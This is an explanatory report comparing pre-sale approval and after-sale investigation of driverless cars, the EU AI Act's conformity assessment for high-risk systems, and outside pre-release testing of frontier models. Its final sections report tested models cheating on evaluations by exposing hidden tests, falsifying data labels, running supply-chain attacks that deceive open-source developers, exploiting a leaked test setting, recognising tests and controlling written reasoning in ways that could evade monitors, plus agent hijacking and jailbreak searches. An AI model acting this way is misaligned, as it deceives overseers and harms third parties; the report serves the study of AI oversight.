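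The European system generally treats updates this way. The maker has to work out whether new software affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker must go back to the authority, which decides how much to examine again. A small change can then take far less than 18 months, though a large one might not. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reported within days of the approval that Tesla had already announced a bigger new version of the software. Traficom saw no need to inspect each car already on the road, because RDW had assessed the car with the system installed.

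The vote on EU-wide approval may take place on 15 December 2026, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels. That would be eight months after the Dutch decision and more than two years after the testing began.

### The American way: sell first, investigate later

In the United States, carmakers don't need approval before selling a car. They certify that the car meets federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards if it suspects a defect. An investigation can lead to a recall, which for software usually means sending an update to every car.

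In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, driving round a school bus that had stopped to let children off, which is illegal in every state. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and 54 days later, on 10 December, Waymo notified it of a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

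Waymo had changed the software before it filed the recall. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo installed its updates by 17 November, but that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted Waymo's 20th violation of the school year on 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to keep its taxis away while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused.

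Meanwhile NHTSA had sent Waymo questions about the software, the hardware, the data and any related system on or off the vehicle, which covers most of what this field calls an AI design. The wide definition turned out to be sensible, because a review of the driving software alone would have missed the cause of a violation in Austin on 12 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo taxi stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

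Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened a second inquiry in November 2026, into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the remedy date. The first investigation had begun nearly 13 months earlier. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

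Thirteen months is not unusually long. NHTSA began examining unexpected braking in Teslas in 2022 and closed the case, which covered 695,000 vehicles, in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). A finding that takes four years is weak evidence about the software the cars are running by then.

### Which order is better

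The case for selling first is that delay can also lead to deaths. Another RAND study, Kalra and Groves's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compared introducing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all the futures modelled, partly because cars improve faster once they are on the road. But establishing that cars are 10% safer takes billions of miles of driving, because the difference in deaths is so small. Regulators are therefore guessing at the death rate whether they let the cars on the road early or hold them back.

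The school bus failure was different because everybody knew the rule beforehand, and a few hours of testing with a parked bus on a closed track might have exposed the fault. An approval procedure is good at catching such faults, but it would have had to cover updates. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. The fleet had already driven 100 million miles by July, according to NHTSA, and an inspector who had approved the system on that record would have had to inspect it again a month later.

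Regulators also need the maker's cooperation whether they check cars before or after they are on the road. RDW depended on Tesla for most of its road data, and NHTSA had to ask Waymo for a list of similar incidents. But RDW can refuse approval until it gets what it wants, while NHTSA is asking about cars already carrying passengers. This seems a good reason to check first for known and testable dangers, though the 18 months help much less with dangers nobody has thought of.

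### Ways round the mileage

Developers and regulators have several ways to learn more from fewer miles. All of them replace some driving with an assumption.

Simulation lets a developer run the software through many more miles than any fleet could drive, and concentrate on the dangerous ones. If a car meets a sudden cut-in once every 10,000 miles, then 1,000 simulated cut-ins provide as many cut-ins as 10 million miles of driving. This assumes that the simulated sensors and road users behave like real ones, and that the developer knows which dangers to simulate and roughly how often they occur. A simulator can easily produce a flooded road, for example, but only if someone thinks to include it. In May 2026 Waymo recalled software because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

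Tests of set scenarios on a track avoid the doubts about simulated physics, and an inspector can repeat them on every new version, but it is hard to cover many situations thoroughly. A thousand clean runs of one manoeuvre would show that it goes wrong less than about three times in 1,000, whereas a thousand runs spread over hundreds of situations show much less about each. The inspector has to assume that the system behaves similarly in the situations between those tested, which is a bigger assumption for a neural network than for a mechanical brake.

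An auditor can also examine how the maker manages safety, including who may release an update, how engineers analyse near misses and how remote assistants are trained. Such an audit could have caught a problem like the wrong answer from Michigan, which no test drive of the car alone would reveal. Like a SOC-2 certificate, its conclusions can remain valid through many software versions, but they are evidence about the car's safety only if a company with good procedures also builds safe cars.

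The remaining option is to release the system in stages and monitor it. RDW has temporarily required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In the first months after the approval, nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with, in RDW's words, no relevant incidents. If that means no deaths, it rules out a death rate about 18 times the American one, a much tighter limit than 250 times. But staged release makes the public part of the test. It also assumes that faults appear in small numbers and mild forms before they kill people, and that the company reports them.

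Tesla's system also relies on an attentive driver, whose monitoring and intervention Traficom calls the system's primary means of managing risk. All the kilometres driven so far therefore reflect the safety of the car and the driver together, and drivers may become less watchful as they learn to trust the car. Six days after the approval, ETSC asked RDW about over-reliance, misuse and driving at night in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). In September, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep, an American congressman asked NHTSA whether the company's driver monitoring works. RDW points out that European cars run different software, so the American evidence does not apply directly to them. It has since approved an update with earlier warnings, which it tested on its track and on public roads, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver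 monitoring*.

### Crash records of driverless fleets

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a large fleet can produce a statistically useful injury rate within a few years. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that it has had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR adds that two independent analyses by journalists support the general claim that the cars are safer.

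Kusano and colleagues (2025) published a more careful comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They work for Waymo, though their crash data come from reports that federal rules require companies to file. They compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025, with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same cities. Crashes between vehicles at junctions showed the largest reduction. Those with a reported injury were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% rarer (76% to 98%). Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer.

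These intervals are far from zero, and there would probably still be a benefit even if the human figures were considerably biased. But at the American average, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would not show that Waymo's death rate is lower. The fall in serious crashes means it probably is lower, if a driverless car's fatal crashes arise from the same situations as its minor ones.

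No inspector could have had these results before the cars were on the road. The results also combine every software version Waymo used during the period, and the data end almost seven months before the release in which Waymo says the trouble with school buses began.

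## The EU AI Act's high-risk systems: rules waiting for standards and assessors

Under EU vehicle law, Tesla had to wait for RDW's approval. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers a much wider range of software, including programs that rank job applicants or recognise faces. For many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, only the company that made the system inspects it before sale.

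The Act bans some uses of AI, puts strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk and puts few on most others. A system counts as high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas such as biometrics, education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also counts if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that existing EU law requires an outside assessor to check, such as many medical devices. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), of the German Accreditation Body, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that because the Act relies on older product laws, its classification takes too little account of the risks peculiar to AI.

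### What the Act requires, and who checks it

The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. It has to identify and reduce the system's risks, check the training data for errors and bias, keep technical documentation, make the system log what it does, give users adequate instructions and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system must be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The provider also needs a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) and a plan for monitoring them after sale.

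Most of these duties have no numerical limits. For example, the law doesn't set how accurate a program that ranks shop assistants must be, or how far its results may differ between men and women. Harmonised standards should supply that detail. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request, and a provider that follows them gets a legal presumption that its system complies.

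A provider has to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The table, based on the European Commission's *Article 43* and a 2026 amendment, shows who carries out the assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Employment, education, critical infrastructure and the other Annex III areas except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
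| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| The same, for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | A public market surveillance authority |
| Medical devices, toys and several other kinds of product | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
| Vehicles, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery | Nobody under the AI Act, because the sector's own law applies |

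### A hiring system and a face-recognition system

Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a vendor that sells retailers a program for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The vendor first has to decide whether the program is high-risk. A hiring tool may be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format, but the vendor must write down its reasons before the sale, register the tool and show the reasons to any authority that asks. The ranking program isn't exempt, because it influences who gets the job.

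The vendor then follows *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and uses its own technical documentation to judge whether the program complies. It also verifies that its design process and its monitoring of the program after sale match the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. Nobody outside the company needs to see the test results beforehand, and the annex sets no minimum number of tests, staff or days.

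Suppose another company sells sports grounds a camera system that identifies banned visitors by their faces, in a country that permits this. The company may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise it must choose a notified body from a list to assess it. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to keep that list up to date.

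The notified body must be designated for the kind of system it assesses. The amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has one code for remote biometric identification and separate codes for the underlying technology, such as image and video processing or audio processing. A body with experience of voice recognition may therefore not be allowed to assess camera-based systems.

Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can also access the training and test data and demand further tests, and if the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can access the trained model and its weights only if other means have failed and it gives reasons. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate. The company pays for the work. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this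 dependence on private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Both companies will want to change their systems. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose that the assessment covered.

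In Schnurr's example, the retailer's personnel department makes a change that probably qualifies. It feeds performance reviews and attendance records into the program, uses the program to choose employees for promotion, and adds a feature that judges applicants' videos. The retailer then becomes the provider and must arrange the new assessment. The vendor must help by providing documents, information about known weaknesses, and access for testing.

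Other changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the unchanged program for all its vacancies, including those for managers. It might retrain the program regularly on the last twelve months' applications, which could slightly alter how different groups fare. It might lower the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's settings page, which changes the risks without changing the code or data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Schnurr leaves these cases open because the answer depends on which changes were anticipated in the first assessment and on guidelines that the Commission had not issued by June 2026. It is also unclear whether a developer that tries a new version on a random share of its live users is still testing or has already put a modified system into use.

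When a changed product needs a new assessment, the Commission's general guide to product law allows the manufacturer to reuse test results for anything the change did not affect. This saves a lot of work on a lift or a boiler, but it is harder to know what a change to a neural network did not affect.

A provider does not need a new assessment for changes it planned in the first one. Article 43(4) makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn after sale, provided that the technical documentation describes the changes. If a certificate took more than a year to obtain, as it typically does for medical devices, and the face-recognition company retrained its system more often than that, it could keep its certification current only if the first assessment had covered the retraining.

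The exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, except that the FDA's reviewers have to accept the plan. Under internal control, the hiring vendor writes the plan, approves it and later decides whether an update stays within it. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition saves work later, and when the provider is its own assessor, nobody else checks whether "retraining on new data" is too vague to assess.

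Small updates can also add up, as in the X-ray example. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that it would add to the burden on companies. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, gave support or input to the series that includes the paper.) The check seems worth the added burden for systems that change every few weeks, since without it the Act might never require a second assessment.

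A change to one system can also make the assessment of another out of date. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's program to estimate the risk of surgery and a second vendor's program to warn when patients on the ward are getting worse. The ward program sets its alarm thresholds from the first program's estimates. When the first vendor recalibrates its program as planned, the estimates for elderly patients improve, but they now differ from those the second vendor used in testing, so the ward program's alarms may become less reliable. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification on its own, so neither clearly has to reassess the combination.

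The rules fit general-purpose assistants worst, because these usually have no first assessment with which to compare a change. A company that builds a recruiting tool on such an assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But if the company just gives the assistant to all its staff, and some personnel staff start using it to compare candidates, Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has become a provider. A low threshold for becoming a provider would include many ordinary employers, while a high one would leave real hiring decisions outside the Act. This is harder to settle when the assistant can plan and use tools, because it may end up being used in a high-risk area without anyone having decided to use it there.

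### Why the rules are late

The requirements for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The two organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. CEN and CENELEC are still developing the rest.

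Missing standards make more work for assessors. Until standards or common specifications cover the requirements, every face-recognition company needs a notified body. So do makers of products whose sector law allows them to skip outside assessment only if they follow the standards. Assessors also have to work out for each system what "accurate" or "robust" should mean, which a committee could settle once in a standard.

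The assessors are also late. Before it can approve any, a member state has to appoint an authority to examine applicants. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that an applicant may work as an assessor, or "notified body", only after the authority has verified it and informed the Commission and the other member states. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities, not all member states had formally done so. According to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, some states are behind in appointing the bodies that designate assessors of AI medical devices.

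Companies and assessors are also waiting for guidance on the law. Planned guidelines listed on IPEX, a platform on which the EU's parliaments exchange documents, include some on substantial modification and on how to designate assessment bodies. Under the 2026 amendment, guidance on how to monitor systems after sale must appear by 2 September 2027, three months before providers of Annex III systems must have their monitoring plans ready.

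The amendment also makes designation easier. Where the product law allows it, an organisation can apply once to assess both a product and the AI in it. Existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them without a separate designation if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles), this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the product rules apply. A body that applied on the last day would have those six months to get its designation. Many of these bodies had too few staff for the medical device regulation, and a faster application does not give them more.

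### The new dates, and the systems that escape

The European Parliament and Council's amendment to the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. It postpones the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products to 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, legislators postponed the rules because standards, guidance, and the setting up of national authorities and assessment frameworks were all late, which would have made compliance much more expensive than they had expected.

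The case for delay is strong for face recognition. If the law requires a certificate before there are enough bodies to issue one, it keeps good systems off the market along with bad ones. The case is weaker for hiring software, because the vendor doesn't need a notified body and can test whether its program rejects women more often than equally qualified men without waiting for a European standard. Without the standard, the vendor would lack the legal presumption of compliance and might have to redo some of its documents later. The amendment nevertheless postpones the rules for both kinds of system by 16 months.

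Critics are especially worried about the systems that companies sell before the rules apply. Under Article 111, a system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that selling one unit in time is enough, so the company can go on selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a hiring program for private employers has no final date. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that such a program "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that companies have an incentive to launch the riskiest systems before the deadline, because those carry the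 most obligations.

The number of systems that stay exempt will depend on how often vendors change them. The original Act's recitals treat a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A hiring program built on another company's language model will probably need a new model within a few years, when the supplier withdraws the old one, and the switch may well bring the program under the Act. A simple scoring program could run unchanged for a decade. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to leave a known fault unrepaired if the repair would make the whole Act apply. Legislators could have closed most of this gap by setting a final date for private systems to comply, as they did for public ones.

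The amendment also had to settle whether products covered by their own laws must follow the AI Act too. Industry groups object to following both. Before legislators agreed the final text, Caroli replied that a chatbot in a doll could tell a child to do something harmful, and that nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until the toy law had rules for AI. Legislators moved only machinery to its own law, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements for it that apply by 2 August 2028. Toys and medical devices stay under the Act, though the Commission can limit duties where the product's law already gives equal protection.

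### What compliance costs

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites estimates that compliance could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost (Laurer and colleagues, 2021) and could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system (Koh and colleagues, 2024).

The €400,000 and 17% figures cannot both apply to the same typical product. If €400,000 were 17% of the total, the system would cost about €2.4 million, which seems a lot for a program that ranks shop assistants. The 17% figure also dates from the year the Commission proposed the Act, three years before the final text. Both figures are upper limits, and a company that already documents its data and tests its software should pay less because it already does work that the law requires.

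Neither figure separates the cost of inspection from the cost of building a system that can pass one. The hiring vendor avoids the notified body's fee and the wait for an assessor, but it still has to write the documentation, set up the quality management system and run the tests. If those tasks make up most of the cost, self-assessment makes compliance faster but not much cheaper.

Marino and Lane are more concerned with time, because they expect that a complex system will often have changed before people finish assessing it. They propose software that checks compliance continuously. The legal definition of a substantial modification reduces this problem, because a routine update leaves the old finding legally valid, but the finding may still be wrong about how the updated system behaves.

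### Whether self-assessment makes up for missing assessors

Self-assessment reduces the number of outside assessors the EU needs. In an invented example, companies sell 2,000 high-risk systems in the areas where providers assess themselves, and outside inspection of each system, including its modifications, would take ten person-weeks a year. If an assessor works 44 weeks a year, inspecting them all would take about 455 assessors (2,000 × 10 ÷ 44). Even a tenth of that number would be hard to find while notified bodies are still waiting for their designations. Article 43(6) of the Act lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to employment, education and the other self-assessed areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

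Under internal control, the assessment still has to be done, but the vendor's own staff do it, and their employer wants to sell the product. An honest vendor may well find faults this way, because the Act requires it to look for them and keep a record, but a dishonest vendor can write a favourable assessment with little fear that anyone will read it before the sale. Internal control is still an inspection in the sense that someone with the legal right to judge the system does so, but it removes the independent check, which is a large part of an inspection's purpose.

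Independent inspection can then come only after the sale. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and overrule a vendor that has wrongly classed its system as low-risk. European hiring software will therefore be inspected roughly as American cars are, but its faults are harder to notice. A television crew can film a driverless taxi passing a school bus, whereas a rejected applicant can't tell whether the program would have treated someone else better. An authority that waits for complaints will miss most faults of this kind.

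It could instead inspect a random 5% of the 2,000 systems each year, which would take about 23 assessors. Each system would have a 23% chance of being inspected at least once within five years (1 − 0.95^5). This might deter carelessness if the fines were large enough, though faults that vendors had honestly overlooked would probably remain. The results would also show how often vendors' own assessments are wrong, which the Commission needs to know before it decides whether to send more systems to notified bodies.

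## Outside tests of frontier models before release

The vendor of a hiring program can sell it in Europe before any outsider has tested it. Several developers of frontier models have voluntary agreements that let outside organisations test the models before release. The developer decides who gets access, to what and for how long.

Four organisations do much of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models for dangerous skills such as hacking and for behaviour their developers didn't intend. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), focuses on skills relevant to national security. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that models can complete without help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not give it.

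### What testers receive, and on what terms

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, an interface that lets a program send inputs to a model and collect the outputs. OpenAI provided the final version, a version without the usual refusals, and the raw chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it answers). It also sent a setup guide for its coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risks. The version without refusals matters because when a model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. METR had more access than an ordinary customer, but OpenAI didn't list the weights or the model's internal activity among the things it provided, so this was still black-box access.

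Anyone who tests a finished product also has to understand the software around the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's attack in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team used early access to study the system's architecture and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security holes, which it first judged useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use. After more analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. With a slightly earlier deadline, CAISI would have reported both holes as harmless.

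The developer can also restrict what testers publish. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on Sol. The same terms applied to METR's 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Testers need no permission if the developer publishes a model's weights. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of the hacking skills of one such model, Kimi K3.

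### How many days they get

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes tests by AISI, Apollo and several others, including SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a security company. The table lists these tests along with METR's test of Sol and CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent.

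| Tester and system | What the tester had | Time stated |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | A near-final version, with its reasoning visible for part of the test | Three days, two of them with the reasoning |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | The model and its raw reasoning | "A limited amount of testing time" |
| SecureBio and Irregular, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Versions for testing biology and hacking skills respectively | None |
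| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | The final version, one without refusals, and raw reasoning | None |
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent (2025) | The product before and after release | "Early access" |

Only Apollo's entry gives a number of days. Other outside reviewers' access to frontier models before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

Apollo's testing took three days, which hardly delays a release. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo considered Astra's low rates weak evidence about its real tendencies, because the test was short and the model often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. AISI also noted that limited time restricted the depth of its analysis. It measured how far Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning, but didn't finish testing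 whether the model can evade monitoring while working with tools.

Neither OpenAI's account of these tests nor METR's report gives staff numbers, so the staff time for the tests cannot be compared with the 104 hours the FDA spends on an average 510(k) review.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time each task takes a skilled person. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

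GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it counts such attempts.

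| How METR counts attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The estimates differ so much because the model completes almost all the short tasks, so its limit can only be measured on the long ones, and there are few of those. If METR counts cheating on the long tasks as success, hardly any failures remain to lower the curve, and the estimate far exceeds the length of the tasks in the suite. If METR discards those attempts, it loses the most informative data, and the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Counting them as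 failures would understate the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR had to assume that Sol followed the trend, which is one of the things testing before release is meant to check.

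AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking skills, so the problem is not limited to METR's tasks. METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats. With more time, it could presumably have reworded some tasks and rerun them.

### When OpenAI knew what the UK institute had found

AISI built a new test for GPT-6 Astra from real cases in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise on which earlier attempts had failed, in a setting where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The test had no real internet connection, and other language models simulated the websites, tools and people on the other end.

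According to OpenAI, Astra attacked software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions first to gain their trust. After AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automated.

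AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the report's main figures: Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The 60 runs in OpenAI's card give a rate of only 12%, so the 12% and 29.2% figures presumably come from different sets of runs. OpenAI says AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when the card came out.

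OpenAI had the essential result by release day. The card is dated 3 September, and although OpenAI revised it several times that month, its list of changes doesn't mention adding AISI's findings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket that was online by 8 September, discusses the findings and criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving them out. It is not public how long before 3 September OpenAI knew.

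AISI was therefore quick enough to inform OpenAI's decision, but customers who wanted the comparison with earlier models had to wait 25 days. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, the full report would have covered OpenAI's latest model for at most 33 days.

OpenAI released Astra despite the finding. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, and OpenAI added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that monitoring and isolation could become less reliable as models improve. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the decision to release Astra was OpenAI's alone.

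### What more time would fix

Longer access would help with some of this. In one of AISI's simulated networks, a typical attack by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. A tester with three days would have to start such a run within the first 29 hours. The tester could run many copies at once, but would have no time to fix a set-up mistake and repeat the runs. AISI also found that results changed when it let models use more computing power than its usual limits allow, and heavier use generally takes longer.

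Better safeguards also increase the time a test needs. AISI's staff look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the time they needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. If that continues, a test of a few days will eventually be too short to tell a strong safeguard from one that would fail in the second week of testing.

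Tests contain errors, which people can find if they have time to read the results closely. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems, about 82 in all, made up 16% of the whole set, so a score near 100% would have been suspicious. OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems.

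A small detail in a test's setup can spoil the test by giving away part of the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI noticed this when it analysed transcripts of the model's work, and has retired the test.

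Testers also need harder tasks, which more days of access would not provide. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. Someone has to write each new task, check it and measure how long a person needs for it, which takes at least a month for a month-long task.

AISI's hardest hacking test shows how quickly such work can lose its value. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the cost of its median run at $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed,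 at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Zero Energy can therefore still separate Sol from its successors, but it can't show which of two successful models is more dangerous, except by how fast and cheaply they get in. (It had an error too. A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.)

The five months spent building the test don't count towards the inspection time, but they are roughly as long as the time between new versions of frontier models. A tester who starts building a harder test when the old one fails will probably finish it after another model or two has come out.

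### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to fix by giving testers more time. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the share of test runs showing it rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. When Hobbhahn's colleagues at Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, the share was 41.1% at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 had reached 27.7% at the second-highest setting.

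Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and rarer when they induced it. Good results in a test that the model recognised may therefore overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Repeating the test narrows the margin of error but does not remove this bias.

The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered in its reasoning that AISI's internet might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified details that showed it was. If it attacked only because it had concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do in real life. AISI still doesn't dismiss them, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

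The percentages cover only what the model writes down. OpenAI's card also includes worrying results from AISI. Without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When told to follow a rule about how it writes its reasoning, Astra complies in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with these abilities could recognise a test without revealing this in what it writes.

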